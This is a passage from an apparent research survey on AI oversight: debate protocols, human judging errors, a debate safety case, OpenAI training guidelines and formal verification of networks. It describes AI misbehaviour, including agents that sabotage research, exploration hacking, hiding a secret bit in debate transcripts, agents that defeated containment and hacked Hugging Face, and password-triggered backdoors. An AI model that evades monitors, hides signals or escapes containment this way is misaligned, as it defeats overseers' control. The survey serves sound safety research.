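The theorems make one part of universality precise. In prover-estimator debate, Alice counts as knowing the answer if a single strategy available to her correctly answers the question and every subquestion in the argument. If she knows the answer and the argument is stable, the judge can learn it from her, even though the judge could never have worked it out alone. The overhead is also limited, as Christiano wanted, because Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice when each claim has few subclaims.

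This definition of knowledge is much narrower than Christiano's. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by learning patterns in data, and debate verifies only the first. For example, the alien matrix method might forecast a bank failure very well but provide no argument whose steps people could judge. Alice would then be unable to defend a true forecast and would lose the debate, so the overseer would not learn something that the model knows. For such cases, Barnes and Christiano look to methods that would give people reason to trust what a model has learned from its data.

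The debate theorems start from a question that has already been chosen, such as whether a computer design has a backdoor, so someone also has to choose the right question. They could always ask whether the design would cause any serious harm, but an honest "no" would then have to cover every kind of harm, and claims of this sort tend to fail the stability condition.

Most importantly, the theorems define truth as human judgment at the bottom of the tree. If people would consistently accept an invalid inference, a protocol can be complete and sound and still reward the model that relies on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong about some questions. The proofs show how correct judgments about small claims can support a conclusion about a large one, but they assume that people understand the small claims well enough to judge them. Christiano's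 argument about simple queries was supposed to establish that part of universality.

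## From a theorem about debate to a trained system

The theorems about debate show that an honest debater has a winning strategy. A developer starts with a model that plays badly, rewards it for winning debates, and hopes that it learns this strategy. Training may not find the strategy even though it exists. In chess, either one side has a winning strategy from the opening position or both sides can force a draw, but nobody knows which, and self-play has not settled the question.

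### Which equilibrium training has to reach

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Debate protocols differ in how strong an equilibrium they offer, which affects what training has to find.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. If Alice starts lying in a new way, honesty is still Bob's best strategy, and what he learned in earlier debates still applies.

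Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then responds to it. Suppose Alice splits a claim into ten ranges and at first never examines the third. Bob can give any probability for that range without losing reward. Once Alice learns to examine it, his careless estimate loses him reward, and by the time he has corrected it, she may have moved on to the seventh. A developer could fully retrain Bob after each change in Alice, which would be closer to the order of moves in the theorem but take much more computing.

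Li and colleagues offer what they expect to be a more stable training target, and a guarantee for each question instead of an average one. The second advantage may be smaller than it looks for a trained network, because training rewards average performance on the sampled questions. Even if the rules reward honesty on every question, the network may still be dishonest on questions that rarely appear in training.

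Dishonesty can also win even when honesty is a dominant strategy. An honest Alice always wins, but a dishonest Alice may win just as often against a Bob who hasn't yet learned to check her arguments. If she does, both strategies earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't push training toward honesty.

### Debate as a learning problem

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that most work on debate analyses a game with a known judge and ignores how the debaters learn to play it. They also doubt that an AI system's main advantage over people will be raw computing power. A system that seems to solve intractable problems, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

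The model consists of T rounds. In each round, Alice proposes an answer to a yes-or-no question, she and Bob exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face. If they knew the judge, they could work out every right answer. They never see the right answers, even afterwards, and have to learn from the verdicts alone. A mistake is a round in which Alice proposes the wrong answer.

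In one example, every debate is about the same question, and each debater can choose between two arguments. One of Alice's arguments is decisive, so the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies. After her other argument, the judge gives whichever answer Bob's reply supports. Alice knows neither the right answer nor which argument is decisive, so she has four combinations of answer and argument to choose from. She picks one at random and keeps it until she loses.

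If Bob always contradicts her, every combination but the right one fails, and she finds the right one after 1.5 losses on average. But suppose Bob always agrees with her. With probability 1/4, Alice starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. The judge accepts her answer, so she never has a reason to change. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least T/4, but Alice loses no more than 1.5 debates on average, so a developer who watched only her win rate would think that training had succeeded.

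This agreeable Bob counts as an optimal player if the aim is to minimize his worst-case losses. Alice might make the decisive argument for the right answer in every round, in which case he would lose all T debates whatever he did. Every strategy has the same worst case, so this aim can't separate good ones from bad ones. Lechner and colleagues propose using regret instead, which for Bob means his losses minus the debates that no reply could have won. They prove that

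$$\text{mistakes} \le \text{Alice's regret} + \text{Bob's regret}$$

as long as the judge's verdicts are reliable. The developer can't simply put Bob's regret into the reward, because knowing which debates he could have won requires knowing the right answers.

Opposed debaters who minimize their worst-case regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, as a second example shows. The debaters know that the right answer to every numbered question is no. For each number, only one of Alice's two arguments withstands Bob, and she cannot tell which, so she loses about half of these debates despite answering correctly. On one other question, e, the judge announces the right answer whatever anyone argues. Cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake, since they can answer no to every number and copy the judge's first verdict on e.

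They fail because the numbered questions already give Alice a worst-case regret of T/2. An Alice who answers e with a coin flip every time has the same worst case as one who remembers the verdict, so both count as optimal. Lechner and colleagues describe this as a case where opposed debaters can't learn, but their proof shows only that the regret objective allows bad learning. An opposed Alice who remembered the verdict on e would also make at most one mistake.

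Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters, which in their model share the goal of giving as few wrong answers as possible. But a developer can't reward a model for reaching that goal without knowing the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows them. So the result describes what an algorithm could learn from verdicts if someone had already built it to seek the truth.

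For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension d as the smallest limit on mistakes that any deterministic strategy can guarantee. They calculate it from a tree of possible histories. At each step the debaters choose an answer and a set of arguments, and an adversary chooses the verdict and the next question to force as many mistakes as possible. The count must include past rounds because the debaters may find out only later that an early answer was wrong.

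### What a few wrong verdicts can do

Now suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict in up to k rounds. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every d there are cases where this forces on the order of dk mistakes.

The construction has one question and 4d possible arguments. If the right answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one argument makes the judge say yes, and either debater can use it. Cooperating debaters can try two arguments per round and finish in 2d rounds. If they alternate between answering yes and no in the meantime, they make d mistakes. But if the judge may wrongly say no up to k times, the debaters have to try every argument k + 1 times to be sure. For d = 10 and k = 20, that takes 420 rounds instead of 20, with 210 mistakes instead of 10. By the theorem, no strategy can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

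Ordinary online learning is much less fragile. There the learner sees the right answer after each prediction, except in k rounds where the answer it sees is wrong. The best algorithms make at most

$$k + O\!\left(\sqrt{kL} + L\right)$$

mistakes, where L is the number of mistakes the learner can guarantee without such errors. With L = 10 and k = 1,000, this is about 1,100 if the constants are close to one. The corresponding figure for debate is on the order of 10,000. If 1% of the feedback remains wrong, an ordinary learner's error rate settles near 1%, while the debaters' error rate may stay many times higher. Most verdicts in the construction carry no information, and the wrong ones can fall exactly on the few that do.

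Lechner and colleagues also prove that the expected number of mistakes can be kept to at most 16kd. They run 4k copies of the learning algorithm, answer with the majority, and let one randomly chosen copy supply the arguments and receive the verdict. The k wrong verdicts can therefore mislead at most k copies.

The lower bound assumes errors in the worst possible places. Errors that fall at random do less harm if they are rare enough. In another of the paper's examples, each question allows four combinations of arguments, and the judge gives the right verdict on three of them. Debaters who argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they continue. If a random third of the verdicts are always wrong, however, the chance of a right verdict is

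$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{3}{4}=\frac{1}{2}$$

and the debaters learn nothing. If only a tenth were wrong, the chance would be 67.5%, and the majority would still lead them to the right answer.

### People who carry out checks wrongly

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study how mistakes arise when a person knows what to check but may do it badly. Their setting has no second debater. A language model with unlimited computing power defends a fixed claim, and a person asks it for details and checks them. Three numbers describe each check:

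- q is an upper limit on the probability that a false claim passes if the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is a lower limit on the probability that the person does carry it out correctly.
- a is a lower limit on the probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer.

A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

The person starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by $1/\bar q$ after every passed check. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, and reject it if a check fails or they run out of time. Zhang and colleagues prove that the person accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. If the claim is true and there is time for all the rounds that the score needs, the person accepts it with probability at least the product of a × c over those rounds.

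The main example is a conference schedule that must have no conflicts. Suppose it has 50 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and the person draws one at random for each check. If only one requirement is violated, each check has a 1/50 chance of drawing it, so q = 0.98. With δ = 5% and a model that always answers adequately, a person who carries out 99.9% of checks correctly needs 149 of them, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is 86%. At 95% reliability, the person needs 157 checks and the guarantee falls to 0.03%. Each extra check makes accepting a false claim less likely but adds another chance of rejecting a true one by mistake. Checking all 50 requirements once would be easier because, as with the harmless contract, a single flaw decides the answer.

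Random checks work better when each is likely to expose an error. To check a matrix product, a person can multiply both sides by a random vector of zeros and ones, and a wrong product passes at most half the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone who multiplies the matrices directly might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, above the 5% target. Five random checks with the same total effort reduce this to 3.3%, and the person still accepts a correct product at least 91% of the time. These figures depend on an assumed measure of how demanding each task is. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it also meets the targets for rejecting wrong products and accepting correct ones.

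The limit c has to hold for every answer the model could give, including one written to confuse the person. Zhang and colleagues take c as given, so anyone applying their work has to justify it for each application. Justifying it seems possible when the person is comparing two times in a schedule, and much harder when the person is deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

### True statements with a hidden purpose

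A debate about whether a bridge is unsafe may have several winning arguments. If one debater, Alice, wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, she can choose true evidence of damage that also points to poor maintenance. The verdict is right, but Alice has influenced what the judge believes about a question nobody asked. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) calculate how much a debater can convey in this way without risking losing the debate.

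The setting is doubly-efficient debate with random steps. An honest Bob makes his own estimate of each probability Alice reports and objects if the two differ by at least 1/(300K), where K is again the sensitivity of the final answer to small shifts in the individual judgments. Alice also knows a secret bit, +1 or −1, unrelated to the question. She raises every report by a small amount Δ if the bit is +1 and lowers it by Δ if the bit is −1.

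If Δ is below 1/(2400K), Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that an honest run of the computation supports her claim. Meanwhile, the information about the secret bit in the transcript grows at least in proportion to

$$\min(1,\ \Delta^2 T)$$

where T is the number of steps. The proof assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99% and that the bit is hard to guess in advance. It measures what an observer could extract from the transcript, and does not show that a judge would notice the signal or change their mind.

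For K = 1, Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps, so Alice needs a debate of roughly that length to convey one bit through this channel. She can convey far more by choosing among correct answers. In a toy example from Holland and colleagues, the task is to find any marked entry in a long list, and both halves contain some. If Alice mostly searches the half that matches her secret bit, a single correct answer can reveal nearly the whole bit.

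As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob challenge the average error of Alice's last W reports. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who shifts every report by 1/(150K√W) or more wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the longer record, and the remedy catches only shifts that all go in the same direction. If Alice raised and lowered alternate reports in a pattern that depended on the bit, her errors would average out to about zero and the transcript would still contain the message.

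### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works on questions that would take a person 5 to 15 days. It runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. A second copy advises staff in conversation and can't run code. It needs a separate argument because it could mislead or manipulate people directly.

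#### The game rewards honesty

Nobody can check directly that the agent's answers are true, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process, M. M would list every possible argument and counterargument, and a simulated human judge would assess each line of debate. Running M would take far too much computation. But if M is usually right, and well-played debates give nearly the same answers as M, then the debates are usually right too.

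The developer needs a proof that debate approximates M, and prover-estimator debate supplies one for stable arguments. Showing that M is right is harder. Some truths are known only from long experience and have no step-by-step defence. These may be common in AI research, where much depends on taste. A false claim can also look valid if a term changes meaning between subclaims. Cross-examination would catch this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

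M also depends on its judges. Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, to measure how often people make systematic errors. They concede that the results may not apply to fields without known answers, and that nobody knows how low the error must be. They expect random errors to cancel out during training. The examples from Lechner and colleagues suggest that whether this happens depends on how much information the verdicts contain, and that a few badly placed errors may do a lot of harm. Since a model simulates the judges, the developer must also show that the model doesn't misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Evaluations might show that it isn't capable of such deception.

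Finally, most of the agent's questions must have stable arguments, but Buhl and colleagues give no evidence that they do. They think a lack of stable arguments would mainly make the system less useful, because the protocol should return no answer to an unstable question.

#### Training converges and explores enough

This claim needs a proof that good strategies exist for debaters with realistic computing power, and evidence that training has levelled off, such as diminishing returns and outputs that look reasonable. But training can level off at a poor strategy, as it did for Alice when her opponent always agreed with her.

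Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that training can find the good equilibrium. Algorithms can solve a Stackelberg game quickly if all its strategies can be listed in a table, which is impossible for debate. Expressing what a model has learned from examples as explicit arguments might also require enormous trees. Two earlier analyses, which Lechner and colleagues discuss, prove that debaters can approach equilibrium efficiently. However, they assume a fixed table of payoffs that the debaters can search, and their result applies to the average of all the strategies played during training, whereas the developer deploys the final one.

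The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids strategies that would earn reward. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main way for training to get stuck, but they call that view "mostly a hunch". One proposed test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on Bob to hold back. This test would expose the Alice with the agreeable opponent, since Bob would soon discover that contradicting her earns him more reward. But in the sketch, the same agent plays both sides during training, so a model that holds back as Alice might also hold back as Bob. Other proposals are to train a separate model to predict the returns to further exploration, or to sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward is available. Buhl and colleagues expect that a robust guarantee will require new methods for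 looking inside the network.

#### Errors stay rare in deployment

The developer keeps training the agent during deployment. The developer uses debates to evaluate every action and retrains the agent at regular intervals with the same reward as before. The evidence for this claim is mostly practical, and has to show that updates come often enough and reach every running copy.

The final paper gets a stricter check. The developer trains a version of the model to judge such papers, runs n debates about the paper, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each of three debates had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, all three would miss it once in a thousand cases. But debates between copies of one model about one paper are unlikely to be independent. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that asking whether a paper contains untrue claims may miss true but misleading ones,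 though they hope that debates about the agent's individual actions will catch some of these. Holland and colleagues study the problem of misleading claims.

If a single error can cause great harm, retraining the agent afterward is too late, so the developer would instead need evidence that the agent's good behavior doesn't depend on its believing it is in training.

#### Rare errors are tolerable

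Buhl and colleagues suppose that the agent makes the remaining errors deliberately, in coordination, and where the judges can't see them. If a 12-hour run consists of 20,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, the developer has to show that no set of about 20 actions chosen by the agent could cause unacceptable harm.

Resetting the data centre helps because bad actions from one run can't build on those from the last. The argument also depends on evidence that the data centre is secure and that the agent isn't extremely superhuman. The papers are harder to contain, since the developer intends to act on them. A single paper that wrongly concludes a new training method is safe might be enough to cause harm.

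### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents defeated containment that OpenAI relied on and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the guidelines for safer training that OpenAI published on 29 September. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage at which a developer rewards a model for its actions, and they rely on alignment training, containment and monitoring.

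For alignment training, OpenAI recommends using AI agents and manual review to clean the training tasks, and penalizing models that exploit flaws in them. It also recommends tracking whether models recognize that they are being tested, and hiding their written reasoning from automated graders so that training doesn't teach them to disguise it. For containment, it recommends attacking the company's own sandboxes with models from current training runs to find gaps before other models do. Its monitoring recommendations include alerts that can pause a run automatically and tamper-proof records of agent activity.

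OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines have a different purpose from the debate safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch. Cleaner tasks and penalties make the reward more accurate where someone can recognize cheating, but they don't provide a judge for work that people can't evaluate. They also don't bound the error rate, so a developer can't use them to calculate the remaining risk. However, a developer can adopt the guidelines now, whereas the debate safety case depends on unfinished research.

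*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries. In those industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment safety cases have mostly been written to justify a finished system at the point of deployment. OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this criticism because they apply during training, although they stop applying before deployment.

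OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to later stages. OpenAI lists safety cases among its new processes, and a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. The company considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone is not enough. It acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach. In the terms of the debate safety case, the argument then depends mostly on the claim that errors are tolerable, and much less on evidence that the model is honest.

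## Formal verification of trained networks

The debate theorems can't show how a particular trained network will play. A developer who wants further guarantees could try to prove that the network behaves acceptably on every input, or could require a proof of each answer it gives without examining the network itself.

### Checking the protocol by computer

A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains such a proof for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports a probability for each random step. It covers the protocol's completeness and soundness for K-Lipschitz computations. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calls the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the underlying paper "just a baby step".

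The protocol takes about twenty lines of code. Each random step produces a bit, and the last bit is the verdict unless Bob objects to one of Alice's probabilities. If he objects, the verifier immediately decides the whole debate.

Unlike the original result, the formal proof doesn't cover memory use, and it counts only oracle queries as time. The Lean code also draws each random bit itself, so the proof doesn't check the step in which Alice and Bob generate it together. The formal theorem is slightly stronger in one respect, because it requires the computation to be stable only around the actual oracle, not every possible one.

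Computer checking is useful because it would catch mistakes like the one in the first version of the main theorem on prover-estimator debate. Irving (2025), in *Outcome indistinguishability*, has since formalized a result meant for further work of this kind. Given a set of tests, some circuit of size on the order of

$$\frac{|Y|\log|Y|}{\varepsilon^2}$$

makes predictions that none of the tests can tell from the truth by more than ε, where |Y| is the number of possible outcomes. Prover-estimator debate relies on a similar construction for Bob's probabilities.

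Lean can't check whether the definitions match the world. In the formal model, a judgment has a fixed probability of coming out "yes". If a rater's answer depends on how tired they are, or on how persuasively Alice words the question, the theorem is still true but no longer describes the debate. So a formal proof supports the claim that the overseer can tell good answers from bad ones, provided that human judgments behave as assumed, but it provides no evidence about what training produces.

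### Proving a property for every input

To verify a network, a developer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. A program then tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set, or to find an input for which it doesn't. Most of the best programs use bound propagation, which calculates limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer.

Suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and has two neurons, a and b:

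$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1), \qquad y = a - b$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The developer wants to prove that the output y never exceeds 0.6. Tests at x = −1, 0 and 1 all give y = 0, but they don't cover the inputs between those points.

1. Intervals. Since x is at most 1, a lies between 0 and 1. Since 2x − 1 lies between −3 and 1, b also lies between 0 and 1. So y is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This isn't good enough, because it ignores the fact that a and b depend on the same x.
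2. Straight lines. Over this range, a is never above the line (x + 1)/2. And b is never below any fixed fraction of 2x − 1, such as a quarter of it. So y is at most (x + 1)/2 − (2x − 1)/4, which equals 0.75 for every x.
3. Cases. If x is negative, both neurons output zero and so does the network. Otherwise a equals x exactly, and b is at least half of 2x − 1. So y is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which completes the proof.

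Larger networks are hard to verify because there can be too many cases to check. Each neuron that could be either on or off may double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could require $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. Good bounds eliminate most of these cases in many practical problems, but probably no method can do so for every network.

The reason is that exact verification is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every network would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "p or not q or r". A 3-SAT problem can be turned into a network by making each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the condition above, the neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if the condition is broken, which happens only when p and r are 0 and q is 1, and outputs 0 for all other true-or-false values. The two-neuron network from the example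 can rule out fractions, because between 0 and 1 its output is zero only at the two ends. Determining whether all these outputs can be zero at once therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. Computer scientists have found no fast algorithm for 3-SAT and widely believe that none exists.

### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with a search through cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples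 to 1,182 others. The problems in both tracks cover a wide range of networks:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice to turn meets set conditions over ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | The label is correct even if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
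| Power grid model | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label is correct despite changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values |

These networks are small compared with language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Parameter count is also only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have just two or three layers and a simplified form of normalization, and they label only about 60% of unaltered images correctly.

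Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this reduces accuracy. One of the competition's networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, labels 57% of test images correctly, while ordinary networks label well over 90% correctly. For 35% of images, the winning verifier can prove that the label stays correct when each pixel value changes by any amount up to 8/255 of the full range. Even on networks trained for verification, 2,994 of 60,000 attempts at such proofs, across six networks, were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each.

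The verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did this 94 times, and the winner did it once. Many verifiers also model networks using exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its numbers. If an output is extremely close to the limit, whether it breaks the property can therefore depend on the hardware and software.

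AI models can already write competitive verifiers. Two researchers made Vibecheck in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, and it came second with no recorded errors. If a verifier outputs a proof that a simpler program can check, nobody has to trust the verifier's code. However, *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such proofs take a lot of memory, and that a verifier has to switch off some of its optimizations to produce them. Ladner and colleagues hope to require these proofs in future competitions.

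To verify a network formally, a developer must first write down the property it should satisfy. If the developer could then prove the right property for every possible input, the proof would establish that training had produced a satisfactory model and that the model would remain satisfactory on new inputs, regardless of which inputs it had seen in training.

### The specification problem

Every property in the competition is a set of conditions on numbers, and nobody knows how to express "the model acts in ways an informed overseer would approve of" in that form.

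The sentence classifier shows how much meaning is lost in writing a specification, even for a simple task. One of its datasets tests whether a chatbot recognizes when a user is asking if it is human. The researchers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to convert them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing them all. A verifier can prove that every point in the box gets the right label. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers.

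In 2018, Christiano considered whether verification could provide worst-case guarantees for AI systems. He wanted a model that never gives an output its overseer would judge catastrophically bad. He was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which the model uses its intelligence to do harm, and less with ordinary mistakes. He suggested three ways to approach the lack of a specification, which he thought looked at first like an unfixable obstacle.

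One way to get a specification is to train a slow, careful model of the overseer. The developer needs this model only during verification, so it could be much slower than the system being checked. If the slow model is reliable, verifying a fast system against it would give the developer a fast reliable model. This comparison would require a specification that refers to more than one network, which the competition's new format allows. But the developer would still have to show that the slow model represents the overseer accurately.

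Amplification could supply better specifications over time. Suppose the developer trusts a model of the person H. Many copies of this model form a trusted overseer, and the developer proves that a new model X never does anything this overseer would call catastrophic. Copies of X can then help H oversee the next model, and so on. This is the inductive argument for amplification, with an added proof that no round of distillation has introduced catastrophic behaviour.

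The developer would still have to trust the first model without a proof of this kind. Christiano suggests limiting that model to a narrow range of questions, using a weaker model that is easier to verify, or replacing the person with the explicit core of basic queries and responses that he hopes to find. He expects such a core to make verification much easier because a table of responses is already a precise specification, so the developer wouldn't need a learned approximation of a person.

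Christiano's third suggestion is to do without a specification. In the two-neuron example, the interval step allowed a = 1 and b = 0 together, although no input produces this combination. This in effect gave an imaginary attacker more freedom than any real one has, so if that attacker can't break the condition, no real input can. He proposes training an attacker with this kind of extra freedom, along with a checker that judges whether its attacks would be catastrophic. The checker would have to judge combinations of internal values that never occur, and the result would be a kind of statistical evidence rather than an ordinary proof.

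One reader objected that most verification methods assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas consulting an overseer is slow and resource-intensive. Christiano replied that a slow specification need not make verification much more resource-intensive. Verifying a property might add little to the resources needed for training if the property is so easy to satisfy that even a random network has it, and the task itself takes nearly all of the model's capacity. But he had no example of a safety property that is both this easy to satisfy and strong enough to rule out malign behaviour.

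The value of even a complete proof of this kind would depend on universality. If the overseer approves a design because it doesn't know about a backdoor, the verifier can still correctly prove that X never does anything the overseer would reject.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A verifier that treats a network as an arbitrary collection of neurons has to check cases that someone who understood the network could rule out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much understanding helps. They trained 151 very small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the transformers averaged 99.9% accuracy.

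The simplest way to prove a transformer's accuracy is to run it on all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, which takes around $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. But Gross and colleagues worked out how the transformers find the largest number. A transformer attends to each number about 3.4 times as much as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most. Because the order of the numbers hardly matters, a proof can assume the worst order and check only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other.

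This proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. A still shorter proof simplifies the transformer further and takes $2^{21}$ operations, but guarantees only 70.2%. Some cruder simplifications guarantee 0.0003%, less than the 1.6% that random guessing would achieve.

The developer doesn't have to trust the explanation, so an untrusted AI model could supply it. Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation gives a valid lower bound for every transformer of this design, so a wrong explanation makes the bound weaker but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using the method to judge explanations, since a more accurate one allows a tighter bound and a simpler one allows a shorter proof.

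Later work has applied compact proofs to transformers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of hours on a clock, and on more general operations from group theory. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs gave meaningful limits, and that more detailed explanations gave better ones. The paper also proposes deriving proofs from a sparse crosscoder, a second network trained to describe a model's activity as a combination of features shared across its layers. This would save researchers from working out every explanation by hand. But modular addition and the group operations have exact right answers, so nobody had to write a specification for human approval.

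Compact proofs could support the claim that a model remains satisfactory on new inputs, because they cover inputs it never saw in training. However, they guarantee performance only on average over a stated distribution. If a proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy, the model could still get nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, and an adversary could choose those inputs.

### Proofs, noise and heuristic arguments

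The main difficulty in scaling compact proofs to larger models is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for everything in a network, and the unexplained part looks like noise. A proof has to allow for the worst possible values of this noise on every input. Over many components, these worst-case errors can compound and become enormous even if the actual errors are small.

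Suppose a network's right answer leads the next best by 5 points, and 100 unexplained terms can each add 0.1 to that lead or subtract 0.1 from it. In the worst case they all subtract, removing 10 points, so the proof fails. If their signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the terms would typically change the lead by about 1 point, and the chance that they would remove 5 or more would be less than one in 100,000.

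The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, studies heuristic arguments as a way to use this kind of reasoning. A heuristic argument can assume that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. If a new observation shows that some of the quantities are correlated, the estimate changes. A valid proof can't be overturned this way, but it also can't assume that errors will cancel out just because they usually do.

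Assuming independence could make arguments about large networks much shorter and provide estimates of rare failures that random tests would miss. But the assumption may fail in the cases that matter most. A network with a backdoor might have 100 terms that look like noise on ordinary inputs but all add up in the same direction when the input contains a secret password. An argument that missed this connection would give a low estimate for the probability of a failure that an adversary could trigger at will. Heuristic arguments could therefore help to show that failures are rare on new inputs, but only if researchers can reliably find the connections that matter.

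### Proving a single answer

A developer can avoid analysing the network by having it prove each answer. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum introduced self-proving models. Chen and colleagues describe these as models that answer a question and then convince a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a fixed algorithm, and the proof may take several rounds of questions and replies.

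Suppose a model has to find the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462. It answers 21 and adds the equation

$$7 \times 462 - 3 \times 1071 = 21$$

The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide the left side, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. The model could not have found such an equation for 7, because every integer combination of the two numbers is a multiple of 21, and an answer of 42 would have failed the division check because 42 does not divide 1,071.

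The verifier rejects false answers regardless of the model's size, internal workings or any malicious intent. In general, this soundness guarantee holds for every input, with at most a small probability of error. Completeness is weaker, because training only makes the model likely to prove its right answers on inputs from some distribution. On an unfamiliar input, the model may fail to prove a right answer, in which case the developer loses a useful answer but doesn't accept a false one.

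This strongly supports the claim about new inputs, as long as the developer runs the verifier every time the model is used. The verifier's verdicts could also serve as a reward during training. But the method only works for tasks where someone already knows how to check a proof. Amit and colleagues train models for computations that have interactive proofs, and deciding whether a contract contains anything that would harm the buyer isn't such a computation. Chen and colleagues' protocols extend single-model proofs to some computations that consult human judgment, under the conditions of robustness or algebraic structure described earlier.

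A proof that a computation ran correctly does not prove that its answer is right. Succinct arguments, which companies already use widely for other purposes, could in principle show that a given output came from a given network. If the network recommends an unsafe design, such a proof shows only that the recommendation came from that network.

Neural interactive proofs replace the fixed verifier with a second trained network. A strong prover network tries to convince a weaker verifier network, which learns from examples to accept true claims and reject false ones. Developers could use this for tasks where nobody can write a checking algorithm. However, soundness depends on how well the verifier has learned, and the prover may find false claims that the verifier accepts. The verifier might be small enough for the methods used in the verification competition, but the specification problem would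 remain, because proving that the verifier rejects every false claim requires defining falsehood as a condition on numbers.

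## Testing for rare failures

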